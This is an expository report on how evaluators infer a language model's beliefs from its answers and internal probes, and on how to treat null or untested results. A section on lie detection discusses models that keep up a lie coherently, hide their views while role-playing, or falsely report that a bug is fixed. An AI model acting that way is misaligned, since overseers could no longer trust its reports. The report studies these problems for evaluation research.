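# What a Language Model's Answers Show About Its Beliefs, and How Evaluations Should Treat What They Never Tested

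## What an evaluation observes and what its silence can mean

An evaluation of a language model is a set of tests of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what it takes to be true. Researchers usually describe what a model takes to be true in terms of belief. For example, they might say that the model believes that Riga is in Latvia, or that it does not believe that anyone is watching it. In this report, an attribute is any proposition or property that evaluators might ascribe to a model in this way.

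Evaluators have to infer a model's beliefs from its text or from numbers inside the network, and often they find nothing that bears on the attribute. The meaning of this absence depends on its cause. The model may have denied the proposition, declined to discuss it, left it out of a longer answer, or never been asked about it, and a results table can easily record all four as the same blank cell.

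An invented example will make the differences easier to follow. Elena Marsh is a cellist, and the proposition is that she is married.

### How a language model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" could be followed by "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

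A model answers questions by the same process. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely continuation, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and because developers train the model further on instructions and replies. So when someone asks whether Elena Marsh is married, the model computes a distribution, with some probability on "Yes", some on "No", and some on "I", which may begin a sentence like "I don't have information about her". Two runs of the same question can produce different replies, so an evaluator who records a single reply has one sample from the distribution.

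The model turns each token of the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers to produce the distribution. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer adds to this running vector without replacing it, as the blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains. Activations are the numbers present at a layer while the model processes a particular text, and parameters are the numbers that training fixed. A prompt changes the activations but not the parameters, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Information counts as encoded if it is in either the activations or the parameters, whether or not it ever reaches the output.

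### Test questions and activation probes

A test question is a prompt that an evaluator puts to the model in order to learn what it believes. The evaluator can sample replies and read them, or can skip the sampling and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, build a measure of credence, meaning degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, out of such probabilities. They take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") to get *as*(p), add up the ways of dissenting to get *ds*(p), and then take the ratio:

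$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The measure ignores replies that neither assent nor dissent. This is deliberate, since a stock reply about what an AI model cannot discuss may have nothing to do with how strongly the model believes p. But the omission makes it harder to tell whether the model has a view at all. Suppose one model puts 0.40 on "yes" and 0.60 on "no" when asked about Marsh, while another puts 0.02 on "yes", 0.03 on "no", and 0.95 on replies that don't answer. The measure gives both a credence of 0.4. Hofweber and colleagues also exclude replies that comment on the model's own certainty, such as "I doubt that", so the measure omits the wording most likely to show indecision. They confine the measure to what they call revealed belief, and it fails for a model that can lie.

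A model's answers can also change with the wording of the question. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) found that models of about 100 million parameters scored under 70% for consistency across paraphrases. Those models were tiny by present standards, so we can infer little about current ones from that figure, but asking each question in several wordings is an easy precaution.

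An activation probe is a small classifier for a model's internal activations. Researchers train it on activations from texts whose labels they know, such as passages about married and unmarried people, and then apply it to new activations. For Marsh, evaluators would run the model on a text that mentions her, take the activations at some layer, and see which label the classifier assigns. The model doesn't have to reply, so a refusal can't prevent the measurement.

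A positive probe reading shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. Minneker (2026), in the course notes *Interpretability*, therefore separates the representational evidence from probes from the causal evidence from patching, where researchers swap activations and observe how the output changes. Carrying information is also different from believing it. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals passed by even though the snow has no beliefs about them.

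### Not believing, and believing the opposite

"The model does not believe that Marsh is married" can mean that the model has no belief on the matter or that it believes he is not married. *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014), which describes a scheme for marking up who believes what in a text, distinguishes these two readings but gives them the same label. One of its examples is a sentence about a mother who worried that a tree might fall on a boy, "but it didn't". Any human reader can see that the writer thinks the tree missed him, but the label would be the same if the writer had no belief about it.

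If B(p) means believing p, then non-belief is ¬B(p) and disbelief is B(¬p). In a consistent believer, disbelief implies non-belief, but not the other way round.

The position of the "not" also matters in Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that", leaving out the variant "p, but I believe that not-p". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than a coherent control ("p, but that's okay") but more often than a flat contradiction ("p, but it isn't"). So they do not seem to treat "I don't believe that" as another way of denying p. However, the models were judging sentences spoken by a character called Robin, so the finding does not establish that the same distinction holds among the models' own states.

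Someone who believes neither p nor not-p may be suspending judgment about p or may never have considered it. Roderick Chisholm's definition of withholding covers both cases, because it requires only that one accept neither a hypothesis nor its negation. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, quotes this definition to attack it, and her counterexamples are hard to answer. Before she raised the matter, most of her readers had no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they weren't suspending judgment about it either.

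Even a person who has considered a question without forming a belief may not have suspended judgment. Friedman imagines two readers who start to wonder whether her mother served as a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One recognizes that he has no relevant evidence and suspends judgment. The other is still going over what he knows when the plumber calls, and he drops the question completely. Neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first is undecided. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, likewise treats neutrality as a positive state. Rocks neither believe nor disbelieve anything, but nobody would call them neutral.

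A model can therefore be in any of four states towards the proposition that Marsh is married, and the evaluation can be in a fifth condition of its own:

- Affirmed: the model holds it true that she is married.
- Denied: the model holds it false, and has her down as single.
- Undecided: the model represents the question as open, perhaps because one article in its training text mentioned a husband and another called her unmarried.
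- No attitude: the model represents nothing about it. Her name may never have occurred in the training text, or only in concert listings.
- Untested: no evaluator asked about her marriage, and no activation probe addressed it.

"Untested" is a fact about the evaluators' work. It is compatible with all four states of the model, and it favors none of them.

The plumber story raises a problem for evaluations. A test question makes the model process the proposition, possibly for the first time, so its answer may reflect a state that the question itself produced. Similarly, Friedman's second reader had no attitude about the jury before he read her paper, and he started thinking about it because he was asked.

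### When the answer is not "yes"

If an evaluator asks about Marsh and gets no "yes", several different things could have happened, and a scoring script that looks only for "yes" will treat them all the same.

We would expect a bare "no" from a model that denies the proposition, but a model with no attitude can also produce it, particularly if the prompt allows only two answers. Some token has to come next, and "no" may just be the more common one after questions like that. Hofweber and colleagues note that forcing a yes-or-no answer changes the text the model is continuing, which is one reason they prefer to leave the prompt alone. The question's phrasing can make a "no" even less informative. If the question was "Do you believe that Marsh is married?", "no" is a correct reply in three of the four states.

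Whether the output is an assertion also matters. A "no" in a role-play, or in a line the prompt told the model to repeat, doesn't commit anyone to anything. Zheng and colleagues tested how models judge this difference in a speaker. When the speaker, Robin, read "p" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 without. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the same change of setting raised acceptance by 6 and 15 points, respectively.

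Zheng and colleagues treat "I don't know whether she is married" as distinct from both asserting p and asserting not-p. On its face, it rules out affirmed and denied. It doesn't separate undecided from no attitude, since a person who has weighed conflicting reports and a person who has never heard of Marsh could both say it truthfully.

An evaluator learns less about the proposition from a refusal, and sometimes learns nothing. A refusal need not mean that the model has suspended judgment. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) compares the two and also describes where the comparison fails. On the evidentialist account it discusses, a person suspends judgment when their evidence supports neither the proposition nor its negation. But a model trained not to discuss the private lives of named people would refuse whatever its evidence was. McGrath gives a human parallel in the dinner guest who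 knows that the food is bland and still believes it after putting the matter out of his mind to enjoy the conversation.

An omission occurs when the model had an occasion to mention the attribute and didn't. For example, when asked for a short biography of Marsh, it writes about her teachers and her recordings but doesn't mention a spouse. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* suggests that silence among people often reflects a conflict between what the source would like the audience to believe and an outside constraint, such as the need to be accurate. If someone would love to deny a charge and doesn't, that is some evidence that the denial would be false. It isn't clear that a model writing a biography faces such a conflict, so it is more useful to ask how often its biographies mention a spouse when it does hold that there is one.

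An unasked question has no output to interpret.

### What a null result is worth

A null result means that a test ran and found no sign of the attribute. Stephens (2011) observes in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that reasoning from absent evidence is common in astronomy, archaeology, biology and medicine, despite the familiar motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some versions of the inference are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. We can calculate how weak such an argument is.

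Let H be the hypothesis that the model believes Marsh is married, and let n be a null result. The test's sensitivity is the share of cases in which it finds the attribute when the attribute is present. Its specificity is the share in which it reports nothing when the attribute is absent. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(H \mid n) = \frac{P(H)\,(1 - \text{sensitivity})}{P(H)\,(1 - \text{sensitivity}) + (1 - P(H))\,\text{specificity}}$$

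With a prior probability of 0.3, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, the probability that the attribute is present when the test doesn't detect it is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785, or about 0.15. In a thousand such cases, 300 would have the attribute, and the test would miss 120 of them. It would also correctly detect nothing in 665 of the 700 cases without the attribute. The attribute would therefore be present in 120 of the 785 cases where the test detects nothing.

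A drop from 30% to 15% is real evidence, but it falls well short of showing that the model does not believe that Marsh is married, and even further short of showing that the model believes she is not. The remaining 85% covers the possibilities that the model denies she is married, is undecided, or has no attitude on the matter, and the test does not distinguish among them.

The chance that the attribute is present after a null result depends mostly on the test's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.95, that chance is about 2%. At 0.1, which might be a fair value for a fifty-word biography that happens to mention no spouse, it stays at 29%. A second null result at the original values would lower the chance from 15% to 7%, but only if the two tests fail independently, and two wordings of one question to one model may well fail together.

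An evaluator can treat refusals the same way, by estimating how probable a refusal is under each hypothesis. If the model refuses equally often whether or not it holds the belief, the probability that it holds the belief stays at 30%. If it refuses half the time when it holds the belief and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, a refusal raises that probability to about 52%. An evaluator who counted the refusal as a null result would have wrongly lowered it.

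An untested attribute has no n to put into the formula, so its probability stays at the pre-evaluation value of 0.3, however many other attributes the evaluators tested and however thoroughly they tested them. Evaluators sometimes skip a question because an earlier screening made the attribute look unlikely. The probability should then be lower, but only because of the screening.

All of this assumes that the sensitivity is known. To measure it, evaluators need cases in which they know the attribute is present, and for beliefs that requires some account of what a belief is. On one view, a belief is whatever best predicts the model's answers, and on another it is an internal state that meets certain conditions. On a third view, the model has no settled answer until someone asks the question.

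## The view that a belief is whatever best predicts the model's answers

Interpretationism is the long-standing philosophical view that to have a belief is just to behave in ways that the belief would make sense of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) lists Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett among the view's proponents and quotes Dennett's claim that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Lederman have restated the view for language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

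On this view, a model believes that Elena Marsh is married if assuming that it does helps predict how it answers a question about her next of kin, how it addresses an invitation to her household, and whether it accepts a bet that she is married. An evaluator doesn't need to find anything in the network that represents her marriage.

We have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A model that addresses the invitation to "Ms. Marsh and her husband" may believe that she is married and want to be accurate, or believe that she is single and want to mislead, so we can't infer its belief without assuming something about its goal.

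DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Dennett himself was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. Wilder partly answers this objection in a blog post by requiring that the predictions come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational. Without that standard, we could explain any behavior by inventing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

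Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by using the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p. The term leaves open whether the system really believes p. For most evaluations a quasi-belief is enough, because someone who wants to know what a model will write about Marsh needs a good prediction, whichever theory of mind is right.

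### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether such predictions succeed. They gave nine language models problems about an unknown with two possible values, in three domains of 500 cases each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, the unknown was which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

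The researchers gave the model 16 prompts about every case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, as a number between 0 and 1, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. In the other 13, they asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a simple question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four decision problems, each framed in three ways. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. In another, they said that missing a sick patient was nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient was sick and lost one point otherwise. At a probability of *p*, the bet is worth 9*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.1, so anyone who maximizes expected value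 should give the same answer to all three prompts.

Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that there is a single hidden number *z* for each case, which they interpret as the language model's credence that the event is real. It also assumes that the 16 answers are related to one another only through *z*. For yes-or-no decision *j*, the probability of a "yes" is given by

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

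where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), and the researchers estimate α and β for each prompt from the data. "Yes" becomes more likely than "no" when logit(*z*) passes −α/β, and β controls how sharply this happens. Suppose the switch comes at *z* = 0.1. If β is 1, a model with a *z* of 0.2 recommends screening 69% of the time, and one with a *z* of 0.05 does so 32% of the time. If β is 5, the figures are 98% and 2%.

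For the prompt that asks for a number, the reply follows a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1:

$$a \mid z \sim \text{Beta}(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi)$$

The distribution of reported numbers has mean *z*, and its spread shrinks as φ grows. With *z* at 0.2 and φ at 20, the standard deviation is about 0.09. This part of the model ties *z* to the ordinary scale of probability. The two prompts with five options use an ordered version of the logit formula.

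Requiring β to be positive makes the response functions monotone, so the chance of acting as if the event were real can only rise as *z* rises. Without some such restriction, *z* could encode anything. For example, we could write a model's 13 decisions as ones and zeros after a decimal point, giving *z* = 0.1011001110100. A function that reads off the *j*th digit would then reproduce decision *j* perfectly, even if the model made every decision by tossing a coin.

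Holding some answers back would expose the coin-tosser, since the other digits don't help to guess the missing one. But it wouldn't expose a model that followed a regular but senseless pattern, such as recommending screening only when *z* was between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.6 and 0.7. We could learn to predict that model, but nobody would want to call *z* its degree of belief that the patient was sick.

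### How well the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder estimated the response functions on one set of cases and made predictions on another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, on which guessing scores 0.5.

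For highly capable models, the index was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models did much worse. The strong models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of *z*, while the weak models' chance of saying "yes" rose only weakly with *z* and with a lot of noise. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and using more flexible curves. Neither change detectably improved the predictions, so the weak models probably weren't hard to predict because of a second belief-like quantity.

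A harder test was to predict answers of a kind that the statistical model had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used a formula with the same α and β for every prompt, and with the threshold τ that the prompt's instructions imply:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

They fitted it to two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined both tests. With the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. Accuracy was considerably lower with weaker models. The success with the most capable models seems to me the most impressive result in the paper, because someone who had learned only correlations among familiar prompts would have had no examples from which to predict the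 new ones.

The weaker models also treated equivalent problems differently, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an instruction with the same threshold. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. For the best models, asking for a probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

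These results support only limited conclusions about a model's beliefs in general. The experiments covered one-off decisions about cases described in the prompt, so they mostly concern conclusions that a model draws from a page of evidence, not stored facts such as that Riga is in Latvia. The analysis also dropped any case in which at least one of the 16 answers didn't fit the required format, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

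More importantly, no value of *z* means "no attitude". A model that had never encountered Marsh's name might answer every question about her based on the share of adults who are married. A *z* of about 0.5 would then predict its answers well, but it would work equally well for a model that was undecided because it had read conflicting articles.

### What the view allows us to fill in

Suppose evaluators have asked about Marsh's marriage in five ways but have never offered the model a bet on it. Whether the model would accept such a bet is an untested attribute. An interpretationist can infer *z* from the five answers and use it to predict whether the model would accept. The confidence this prediction deserves depends on how accurate such predictions have been on held-out bets. It might be high for a strong model and a question like those in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

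But all of their predictions started from some answers about the case at hand. To predict whether a model would bet that a player was a werewolf, they used its other answers about that player. Without such answers, they could have used only the distribution of *z* over other cases. So if the evaluators have asked nothing that bears on whether Marsh has a sister, the view gives them no way to fill in "believes that Marsh has a sister". That attribute keeps its prior probability, though evaluators may still be able to bound it.

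Many untested attributes lie between the bet and the sister. If the model is rational and believes that Marsh is married, it should also believe that she isn't single. Evaluators might therefore infer the second belief from the first without testing it. This inference is only as safe as the assumption that the model respects such connections. Evaluators can check that assumption by holding back the model's answers to related questions and seeing how often they can predict them.

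If attributing a belief to a model predicts its held-out answers poorly, we can't conclude under interpretationism that the model denies the proposition. A denial is also a belief, so we can attribute it only if it predicts the model's answers. If neither "believes she is married" nor "believes she is single" predicts the answers well, the model has no definite belief about whether she is married.

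Even good predictions can leave the content of a belief open. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that adopts a version of interpretationism, gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and realizes that he has left his keycard at home. We might say he believes it's on the bed, in the bedroom, or in his coat pocket. Many such descriptions would predict the same behavior, and on this view there may be no deeper fact about which of them is his belief. An evaluator who chose "on the bed" would be adding a detail that no answer supports.

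### Do incoherent answers rule out belief?

Interpretationism assumes that a believer is roughly rational, so irrational answers are a direct problem for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that Davidson and David Lewis both required coherence before attributing any beliefs. Davidson thought that an isolated "belief" that didn't fit with the others wouldn't be a belief.

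Researchers have tested models for coherence for years. Besides the paraphrase test described earlier, Hase and colleagues checked whether models followed entailments. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should accept that a viper has a brain. They also checked pairs with no logical connection, since changing a model's answer about whether vipers are vertebrates shouldn't change its answer about whether they are venomous. Their small models showed mixed consistency under entailment, and Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. They also warned against requiring strict consistency, which would disqualify many things that people sincerely say they believe.

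Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, raised the objection again with CoherenceBench, a set of tests for whether a model's confidence obeys the laws of probability. One test uses two-step questions, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" Suppose we tell the model who the director is and ask only for the spouse. Anyone who can answer the original question correctly can answer this one, so confidence shouldn't fall. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. For their main model, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, confidence fell on 31% of the questions.

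Measuring confidence by asking the model to state a probability reduced the violations to 4.9%. This drop doesn't show better coherence, because the model gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, which left little room for one probability to exceed another. Its stated probabilities for competing answers to the same question added up to far more than 1.

I wouldn't read the 31% as the share of questions on which the model's beliefs are incoherent. Agreement among sampled answers measures credence only if the model samples its answers in proportion to its credences, as Matta and colleagues say. They propose attributing a violation to the beliefs when the measure is stable under paraphrase, but their sampling measure wasn't very stable, since rewording a question moved it by 0.163 on average. The measure is also noisy. If a model gave its main answer to each question exactly 80% of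 the time, 16 samples of each would put the two questions in the wrong order about 41% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial, so noise probably doesn't explain all of them.

An interpretationist can also reply that beliefs don't have to be exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. Smolin and Wilder note that people's numerical judgments violate the axioms of probability too, so they treat each answer as a noisy sign of *z* rather than as the belief itself.

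I think this reply works for claims like "the model considers this patient more likely to be sick than that one", which can hold despite a fair amount of noise. It works less well for inferring further beliefs by logic. If confidence can fall when a question gets easier, we can't assume that a model that believes p also believes everything p entails.

We also can't count on larger models to fix the problem. Matta and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and most of their coherence measures, although larger models were less sensitive to rewording. They also report that training on human feedback and letting the model reason step by step made confidence more useful without making it coherent. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) designed multiple-choice questions on which any option counted as correct, to test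 whether a model stuck to its choice without also testing whether it could solve the problem. They found that size alone didn't improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures.

### Which conversation has the belief?

Some of the inconsistency may come from combining answers from what should count as different believers. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change in a prompt can produce very different behavior. They consider the response that each session creates a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another instance is writing. Chalmers similarly ties quasi-agents to threads of conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider whether a single stable goal, such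 as pleasing the user, might explain both the chess and the poetry.

To test coherence, an evaluator can ask a model for a set of probabilities in separate chats and then ask for the same set within one chat, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes. A model that is coherent only within each chat satisfies a weaker hypothesis than one that is also coherent across chats, but that may be enough to attribute beliefs to the instance in each chat.

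Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters. They had two models reason about a case without naming a probability, saved five pieces of reasoning, and then asked for a probability five times after each. Over 30 cases in each domain, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. So a test result from one conversation is some evidence about what the model will believe in the next, but not a fixed fact about the model.

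### When talk is the only behavior

Smith and colleagues raise a difficulty that better coherence wouldn't remove. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. If a dog wants food and walks to the cupboard, we can guess that it thinks the food is in the cupboard. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so we have to infer both from its behavior alone.

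The most convincing evidence that a person is lying is that they act against what they say, like a man who tells everyone the bridge is safe and then takes the long way around. In conversation, a model's only behavior is more talk. If a model's answer in one chat is that Marsh is married and in another that she is single, at most one of these can be true, but there is no other behavior to show which one it believes.

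Smith and colleagues give a real example of the problem. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty getting the model to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the original prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its statements were honest. Someone who assumed Gemini still believed it was Gemini would have called the same statements lies.

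One reply is that producing text can be a form of action. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that much human activity now takes place in text, and that we wouldn't deny beliefs to a person whose whole life was confined to it. They cite experiments in which models adjusted their offers in bargaining games after playing the other side. Many of the prompts for Smolin and Wilder's decisions also help by specifying the goal. When a prompt sets the penalty for missing a sick patient, and the model adopts that goal, the evaluator only has to infer the belief.

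But a model accepts a bet only by writing that it does, and it has no points to lose. A model hiding its view of a player in Werewolf could report a low probability that he was the werewolf, vote to spare him, and decline every bet against him. Its answers would be coherent, but the inferred *z* would be the credence of the character it was playing. Smith and colleagues note that follow-up questions are unreliable precisely when a model is keeping up a lie.

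They suggest that more agentic models may avoid this problem, because a model that edits files and runs programs can act against its own statements. If a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and then writes a workaround for the same bug, the workaround is evidence that it didn't believe the report. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that such agents are natural candidates for having beliefs and desires, but caution that the goals come from the user's prompt and that current agents start each session without lasting memories. Actions would also be evidence only of beliefs that affect the task. An agent repairing software might never do anything that depended on whether Elena Marsh was married.

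## The view that a belief is an internal state meeting certain conditions

Suppose the coding agent's network contains the information that Marsh is married, but nothing the agent ever does depends on it. On the representational view of belief, the agent may still believe that she is married, because the belief is a state inside the network. An answer to a test question is only evidence of that state. The agent could be in that state without giving the matching answer, or could give the answer for some other reason.

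Herrmann and Levinstein develop a version of this view in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They concede that many accounts of belief require no such mechanism, and that people explained each other's behavior by beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They look inside language models for a practical reason. An economist can learn what a person believes by paying for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not be motivated by it. But researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and rerun a conversation from the same point.

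### Carrying information and believing

Carrying information is not enough for belief, since even tracks in the snow do that. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a genuine representation of the world need not be a belief either, because a belief is judged by whether it is true. Someone who daydreams about running the kitchen of a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake, but someone who wrongly believes he runs it has, even if the belief makes him a more confident cook.

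This is a problem for a pre-trained model, one that developers have trained only to predict text. Its internal states function properly if they help it predict text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the training text best, that picture would still be functioning properly, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models don't generally have beliefs. Further training may change this, because internal states can acquire the function of being true when human raters reward truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a camera, or training text that developers chose for its truth, might have the same effect. They admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, and they leave open how close the connection to truth has to be.

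An activation probe can't easily test a condition like this. The activations for true and false sentences might look much the same before and after the further training, even though only the later ones could be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein care less about what the training was for, because a system can track the truth as a means to some other end, as humans do although evolution selected them for reproduction. They ask what a representation is like now, and set four conditions for calling it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees.

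### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if the tags we read from it are mostly correct for statements about which the model ought to have true beliefs. Evaluators therefore can't test it on free will or Keynesian economics, where they have no agreed answers to check against. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. A model can meet this condition and still be wrong about Marsh, because the condition concerns its record over many settled questions.

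Researchers usually test an activation probe's accuracy on statements outside its training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which a probe using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model, reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements.

A model trained only on text about an invented world in which Riga is the capital of Spain could have tags that are coherent, work the same way in every subject, and guide everything it writes, yet fail the accuracy test. Most of us would probably say that this model has false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this answer, suggesting that for a model trained on specially made text, it may be better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given that text. They prefer accuracy for ordinary models because it is much easier to check.

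An activation probe's accuracy also can't show by itself that the probe has identified a belief. The statements that evaluators can label with confidence tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected either of those properties would score about as well as one that detected truth.

### Coherence

Coherence requires the tags to follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly. If "Riga is in Latvia" gets the tag "true", then "Riga is not in Latvia" should get "false", and a paraphrase should get the same tag as the original. Combinations of sentences, such as "Riga is in Latvia and Proust was French", should also get tags.

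A representation of "true and contains no negation" would fail this condition. It would correctly tag "Riga is in Latvia" as true and "Riga is in Estonia" as false. It could be perfectly accurate on affirmative sentences about any subject, and the model could rely on it to answer questions about them. But it would also tag "Riga is not in Estonia" as false, so a sentence and its negation would both be tagged false.

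Something similar happened in an earlier paper by Levinstein and Herrmann, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained activation probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts held out from training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%.

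They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences. The model might still have had a coherent representation that these probes missed.

### Searching for beliefs by coherence alone

Before that critique, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without labels. They worried that models learn to repeat human errors, and that human raters may reward falsehoods they can't detect. They hoped that few features besides truth would behave consistently under negation, so that consistency could replace labels.

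Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one with the answer "No" (*x*⁻). The researchers record the model's activations for both and train an activation probe to assign each text a probability *p* of being true. The training minimizes this loss over *n* questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

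The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", so the researchers first subtract each group's average activation, hoping to stop the probe from detecting only the last word.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe with access to labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4%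 to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the model had an inner state that stayed the same while its answers changed.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true" and the evaluators take the more favorable reading. At the fourth-last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012. These averages nearly minimize the loss because they add up to almost 1 and one is close to 0. But only about half the statements in each group were true. The probe had learned to recognize negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the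 averages as Burns and colleagues did.

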